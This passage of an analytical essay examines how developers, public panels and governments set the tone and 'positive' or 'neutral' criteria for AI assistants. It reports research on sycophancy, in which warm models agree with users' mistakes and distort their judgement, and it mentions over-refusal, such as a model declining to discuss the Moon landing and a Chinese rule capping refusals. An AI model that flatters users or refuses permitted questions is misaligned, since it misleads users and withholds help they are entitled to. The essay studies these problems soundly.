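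Cheng and colleagues varied tone and sycophancy separately. In their first experiment, half of the replies were warm and informal, and the other half had the same content in a neutral, machine-like style. The style had no significant effect on how right participants thought they were or on their willingness to make amends. Sycophantic replies were just as misleading in a flat tone, so the researchers doubt that changing the style would protect anyone.

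*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides what users perceive as sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When people rated chatbots built to be more or less sycophantic, the two groups' ratings differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but only 0.46 on excitement. Enthusiasm was therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot was sycophantic.

This is compatible with the finding that warmth training makes models less accurate and more sycophantic, because the experiments tested different things. Cheng and colleagues changed only the wording and held the content fixed, whereas training or instructing a model to be warm can change both. Warm wording therefore does no particular harm by itself, but asking a model for warmth may also produce unrequested agreement.

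OpenAI's example of the warmth setting illustrates the risk. It shows two replies to a request for interview tips. The less warm one recommends researching the company, practising answers, preparing examples, bringing questions and confirming the logistics. The warmer one begins "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practising out loud and showing curiosity about the team, but leaves out research and logistics. OpenAI promises the same length and completeness for the less warm setting, but only a kinder, friendlier tone for the warmer one. These are short illustrations, not test results, and leaving out a tip about logistics is trivial, but leaving out a warning about a drug would be serious.

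### Bounds on personalisation

Few people defend unlimited choice for users. OpenAI said in 2025 that users should be able to adjust the default "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", which leaves the company to decide what is safe. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed a more explicit, three-tier arrangement in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). National and international rules set the outer limits, the company sets its own limits within those, and users personalise the model within both.

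The scheme works well for tone as long as everyone agrees on what counts as tone. Users should clearly be able to choose whether a model uses emoji, but not whether it fabricates survival figures. Approval is harder to classify. A user who wants encouragement about his novel is expressing a taste, but encouragement about cutting off his sister also affects her. The company would usually decide which requests count as tone, and it has a commercial interest in that decision. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to fix this, since the replies that distort people's judgement also make them return.

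Adults are free to choose flattering friends, so a company that refuses to sell flattery could be called paternalistic. This objection has some force when the choice affects only the user and the user knows what they are choosing. Users who choose a setting labelled "warm" don't know what they are choosing if it also makes the model more likely to agree with their mistakes. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also doubt that the case against sycophancy is complete, and are running experiments on how people respond to different levels of it.

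Developers could fairly easily check whether a warmth setting affects accuracy by asking a model the same factual questions at every setting, with and without the user stating a mistaken belief, and comparing the error rates. If the rates match, the setting changes only the wording, and users are the right people to choose it. If the rates differ, users are also choosing how often the assistant misleads them, and developers should correct the difference or at least tell users about it.

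Even a setting that passed this test could not establish what is true or whether a user deserves approval. The woman with the biopsy report can decide whether she wants gentle words, but "invasive carcinoma" means the same thing at every setting. People who never open the settings menu still get the tone the company chose, as they did when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational in January 2026.

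## Public input and law as sources of the criteria

Users disagree about how an assistant should talk to them, so a company that sets a default tone has to overrule some of them. Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory probably couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument, since people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value. Building it into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it.

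Gabriel discusses several ways to look for such principles. Developers could start from what people with different outlooks already agree on, such as basic human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, a condition the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting and discussion.

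The veil of ignorance helps with some questions about tone. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a quiz player or a frightened patient would probably reject a warmer default that gave the patient worse medical information. The veil helps much less in deciding whether to use exclamation marks, because people behind it don't know their own tastes and nobody is badly harmed either way.

One objection is that fairness is a moral idea too, so people who disagree about values may also disagree about who should vote and how to count the votes. A vote on those questions would need its own rules. Gabriel accepts that this regress is a danger. He replies, borrowing from the economist Amartya Sen, that no perfect procedure exists, but people can still compare imperfect ones and support those that work best. This seems right, since people often accept an election they have lost without thinking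 the voting system ideal.

A more practical difficulty is that people may agree on a word but not on what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but "substantive divergence" over how to interpret them. In a worldwide vote for "positive" assistants, some people could easily be voting for kindness and others for optimism.

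### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues then trained a model on the resulting rules, as they describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

The 1,002 participants were US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

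Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before submitting any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person. The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement. To show participants what kind of statement was suitable, the researchers wrote 21 of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

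The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, leaving 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. This reason is sensible, but it meant that participants could only influence what Anthropic's training method could change.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The score for a statement *s* is

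GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

where each term is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81, while one that everybody in group A and 30% of group B support scores only 0.30.

The researchers decided how many of the public's ideas to keep and set their final wording. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 and they thought training was more likely to work if the two constitutions were similar in length. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group if the groups agree equally. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

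About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues also found that it had "a more positive valence", meaning that over half of its principles encourage something good rather than forbid something bad. "Positive" here describes the form of the rules, which is a sixth sense in addition to the five in the ferry example. But one principle also asked for the response that is "most friendly".

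The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the models about equally helpful and rated the one trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly better for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

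The public model also had a different tone. When the researchers complained about a shopper with too many items in the express queue, the public model suggested giving people "the benefit of the doubt", while the other model declined to judge the shopper. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was real, and the other model refused to answer. Although the public model's constitution included a rule in favour of friendliness, the model sounded less polite in some of its answers on controversial topics, perhaps because the constitution placed less emphasis on avoiding condescension.

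These are selected examples, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also gave every principle equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. If the friendliest reply to the biopsy question is not the most objective one, the public constitution has no rule for choosing between them. The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

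### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI asked people whether they agreed with its own rules. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the US. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

OpenAI showed participants invented requests on subjects where people might disagree about the best reply, with four possible replies to each. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to cover different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked the replies, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, a listing of the published data, gives 1,078 requests and 18,384 evaluations, an average of about 17 per request.

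A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% is encouraging, but it depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement could come from that training rather than the written rules.

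OpenAI used a researcher and an automated system to look for changes that would reduce the disagreements. The researcher noticed things the system missed, for example that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposed changes, weighing them against safety policy and product plans. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants. It says it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Spec.

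OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that one accepted change clarified the rule on political content for a broad audience. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI declined to allow political content tailored to particular people and put off a decision on erotica for adults. The company may have had good reasons, since participants considered one request at a time and had little cause to think about large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI could accept or reject any change, so in Coyne's terms the participants provided evidence and did not hold authority.

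The revised Spec appeared on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit public input with "several other improvements", without listing them. The same revision expanded the principles for the models' default personality, but the notes do not attribute that change to the survey. There is no sign that the public had much influence on how upbeat ChatGPT should be.

OpenAI later released a dataset called CoVal to find out why people disagree. The dataset pairs requests with criteria that participants wrote for them, so that researchers can identify the values behind a ranking. One trade-off OpenAI mentions is "empathy versus directness", which is close to the choice between the kind and the blunt reply to the biopsy question.

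### How much preferences vary

Surveys like these use questions chosen by a company, whereas Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants ask their own. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US, and encouraged them to talk to language models about values and controversial subjects.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, describes the procedure. The participants came from 75 countries. Each first wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences about how an AI should behave, and described their own values. They then wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The scale hid the underlying scores of 1 to 100 so that people would not fix on particular numbers. The highest-rated model continued the conversation.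 The two national samples had 300 people each, because the researchers could match age, gender and ethnicity only in those countries.

Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings depended on which people they sampled. Since every rating links to a participant's profile, other researchers can check whether a result reflects a country, an age group or a few unusual people. However, participants also chose different topics, so a difference in ratings between two countries may partly reflect what people there asked about. The researchers selected the models and the sample, but PRISM records preferences rather than rules, so nobody had to agree on a final wording.

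*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, suggests that ordinary preference data miss much of the variation in what people want. The study surveyed representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. This is a problem for training because annotators can only choose from the replies they see. If all four replies are cheerful, an annotator who wants a plain answer cannot choose one. Zhang and colleagues found that deliberately generating more varied replies helped models learn different preferences, and they used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons.

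OpenAI's happy-story experiment had the same limitation, since one model wrote all four continuations in each set. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a preference dataset from an international values survey with nationally representative samples, to counter models' tendency to reflect Western values. The survey's designers chose the questions, mostly without chatbots in mind.

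### What a voting rule can and cannot do

However good the sample is, someone still has to turn many opinions into one default. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is harder than it looks. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
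- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people order X and Y, not on what they think of a third option.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Suppose an assistant could be plain, friendly or effusive. From best to worst, Ann ranks these plain, friendly, effusive; Ben ranks them friendly, effusive, plain; and Cara ranks them effusive, plain, friendly. By two votes to one, the group prefers plain to friendly, friendly to effusive, and effusive to plain. Majority voting fails the first condition because these preferences form a circle. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons in effect uses the Borda count, which avoids circles but fails the third condition.

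Some votes about tone can still succeed despite Arrow's theorem. Cara's ranking is odd because she prefers both extremes to the middle. If everyone has a favourite level of cheer and likes other levels less the further they are from it, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the median person's favourite level beats every other. This helps with a dispute about one setting. It helps less when "upbeat" covers both a friendly manner and approval of the user's plans, since people can then disagree about each of them separately.

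The choice of voting rule matters even when majority preferences don't form a circle. Suppose that 40 of 100 users like the plain assistant best, 25 the friendly one and 35 the effusive one, and that everyone who prefers the plain or effusive assistant ranks the friendly one second. If users vote only for their favourite, the plain assistant wins with 40 votes, although the other 60 users like the friendly one better. If they vote on each pair, the friendly assistant wins, beating the plain one by 60 to 40 and the effusive one by 65 to 35.

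*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should choose such rules openly. One proposal is to have several people rank the same outputs, combine the rankings with a stated voting rule, and train the reward model only on the combined ranking. Another is to train a model to predict how different kinds of people would judge an output, then combine the predictions. The paper also recommends rules that near-copies of an option cannot distort, because language models often produce near-copies. For example, if four of five candidate replies are effusive, people who like effusive replies may split their votes among them and let the plain one win.

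*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, reports conditions under which current alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of a voting rule. This is a reason to state the rule in advance, even though Arrow's theorem means every candidate rule will have some fault.

### Majority or consensus

The researchers behind the public constitution used consensus between groups to avoid a "tyranny of the majority". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still objects that the process was a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The two rules differ in an invented vote where group A has 60 people who mostly enjoy encouragement and group B has 40 who mostly find it tiresome.

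| Proposed rule | Support in A | Support in B | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open every reply with encouragement | 95% | 30% | 69% | 0.29 |
| Encourage users who seem discouraged | 60% | 70% | 64% | 0.42 |
| Never compliment the user | 5% | 80% | 35% | 0.04 |

If only one rule can pass, choosing by overall support selects constant encouragement, while choosing by consensus selects encouraging people who need it. The consensus choice seems better here because, although five fewer people support it, it doesn't leave most of group B with an assistant they dislike.

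Relying on consensus leaves the most disputed questions to the developer by default. None of the three proposals comes near the 0.723 threshold for entering the public constitution, so under that rule the constitution would not mention encouragement. The model would still have some tone, which would depend on its other training. Consensus works best on questions where people already agree. The low polarisation that Huang and colleagues report may partly reflect this, as abstract statements such as "AI should be respectful" are easy to support.

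The result also depends on how many groups the software finds. A rule with 88% support in every group scores 0.77 with two groups and passes, but 0.68 with three groups and fails. A minority too small to form its own group gets no special protection, which is where the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is strongest. Even a tiny group can block any rule if the software recognises it. For an ordinary question of tone, requiring consensus, with a majority vote as a fallback, would probably be reasonable as long as the developer announced both before counting.

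### What China's rules mean by "positive"

A government can also set criteria for model output by law, and China's government has done so using the word "positive". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

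Article 5 encourages the use of generative AI to produce "positive, healthy" and uplifting content, but sets no penalty for gloomy stories. The binding rules are in Article 4, which requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and friendliness. It also forbids content that, among other things, incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or spreads prohibited false information.

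The measures define "generative AI technology" but not "positive". Related rules suggest what "positive" means. Regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that supports mainstream values. The 2020 rules on online content list what the authorities want people to publish. The list begins with Xi Jinping Thought and the Communist Party's policies, and also covers China's economic achievements and content that promotes unity and stability.

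This is closest to approval of the topic among the five readings in the ferry example. A sad poem about a soldier who died for his country would presumably count as positive energy and a very cheerful joke about the Party's leaders would not, so a sentiment classifier would get both wrong.

Article 8 also requires providers to write clear and specific annotation rules that comply with the measures, to train their annotators, and to check samples of their work. OpenAI's researchers decided for themselves that explicit text should be at the bottom of the scale, whereas a Chinese provider has to start from the state's list.

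In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee turned the general terms into a test that works as an operational definition. It listed 31 risks, with violations of the core socialist values as the first category, and told providers to maintain at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. Models also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of questions that they ought to answer. The upper limit on refusals suggests that the committee knew companies might respond to vague rules by refusing too much.

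### What the US order means by "neutral"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

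The order gives no general definition of ideological dogma and develops only one example, DEI, which it describes as including ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many researchers regard unconscious bias as an empirical subject, so a vendor could find that the two principles conflict. The order is also an awkward standard of neutrality because it names only one side's ideas as dogma.

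The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance in December 2025 that relies mainly on disclosure. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card (a summary of how a model was built and tested), and a way to report outputs that break the principles. The order directs officials to allow for technical limitations and, where practicable, to avoid demanding model weights.

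| | China's measures | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Main terms | "Positive, healthy" content; core socialist values | Truth-seeking; ideological neutrality |
| Source of their meaning | Lists of encouraged and forbidden content in several rules | Short descriptions, with DEI as the example |
| Who must comply | Providers of public services in mainland China | Vendors of language models to federal agencies |
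| Who interprets the terms | Regulators, after companies test themselves | Agencies, using vendors' documents |
| Possible penalty | Orders to correct or suspend the service | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

The US order contains no rule on cheerfulness, so a vendor could sell the government a very upbeat model as long as the tone did not make the model less truthful.

### Legitimacy, censorship and vagueness

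Elected governments have a better claim to speak for the public than a panel of 1,000 people that a company recruited. Gabriel argues that democratic processes can give a decision legitimacy because people have endorsed it, not merely because someone can justify it. A law can also bind every company, including those that profit from flattery, and voters can remove the politicians who passed it.

This argument supports the US government's rules much more than the Chinese government's. Chinese voters cannot remove the officials who decide what counts as positive, and people who think the rules are wrong risk breaking them by publishing their reasons. Gabriel also points out that governing a territory does not in itself confer the right to determine how AI is used there. An elected president signed the US order, but Congress did not debate it, and a later president can revoke it. The order's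 narrow scope makes this less worrying, since a government may specify what it buys, much like any other customer. Companies can still sell different models to everyone else, though a vendor that wants to maintain only one version has a reason to make it acceptable to the government.

Governments also have an interest in the criteria, because they gain when an assistant speaks well of them, just as a company may gain when its assistant flatters users. Vague legal terms make this interest more dangerous, because a provider that cannot tell where the limit is will stay well away from it. If "harms the country's image" could cover a true account of a famine, a cautious company will train its model not to discuss famines.

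Some vagueness is unavoidable in such laws, because no legislature could list every harmful reply in advance. "Friendly" in the public constitution is no clearer than "healthy" in China's measures. But vagueness has wider consequences in law, because a regulator who reads "healthy" broadly changes every lawful assistant in the country. If Anthropic's researchers misread "friendly", users get a slightly odd assistant and can switch to another. A state therefore needs more precise terms and an independent body to hear appeals.

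China's Article 4 also requires providers to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable, so both legal texts address accuracy. A rule about accuracy is easier to defend than one about positivity or neutrality, because a doctor in either country could confirm that the cheerful reply to the biopsy report is misleading without knowing the government's values.
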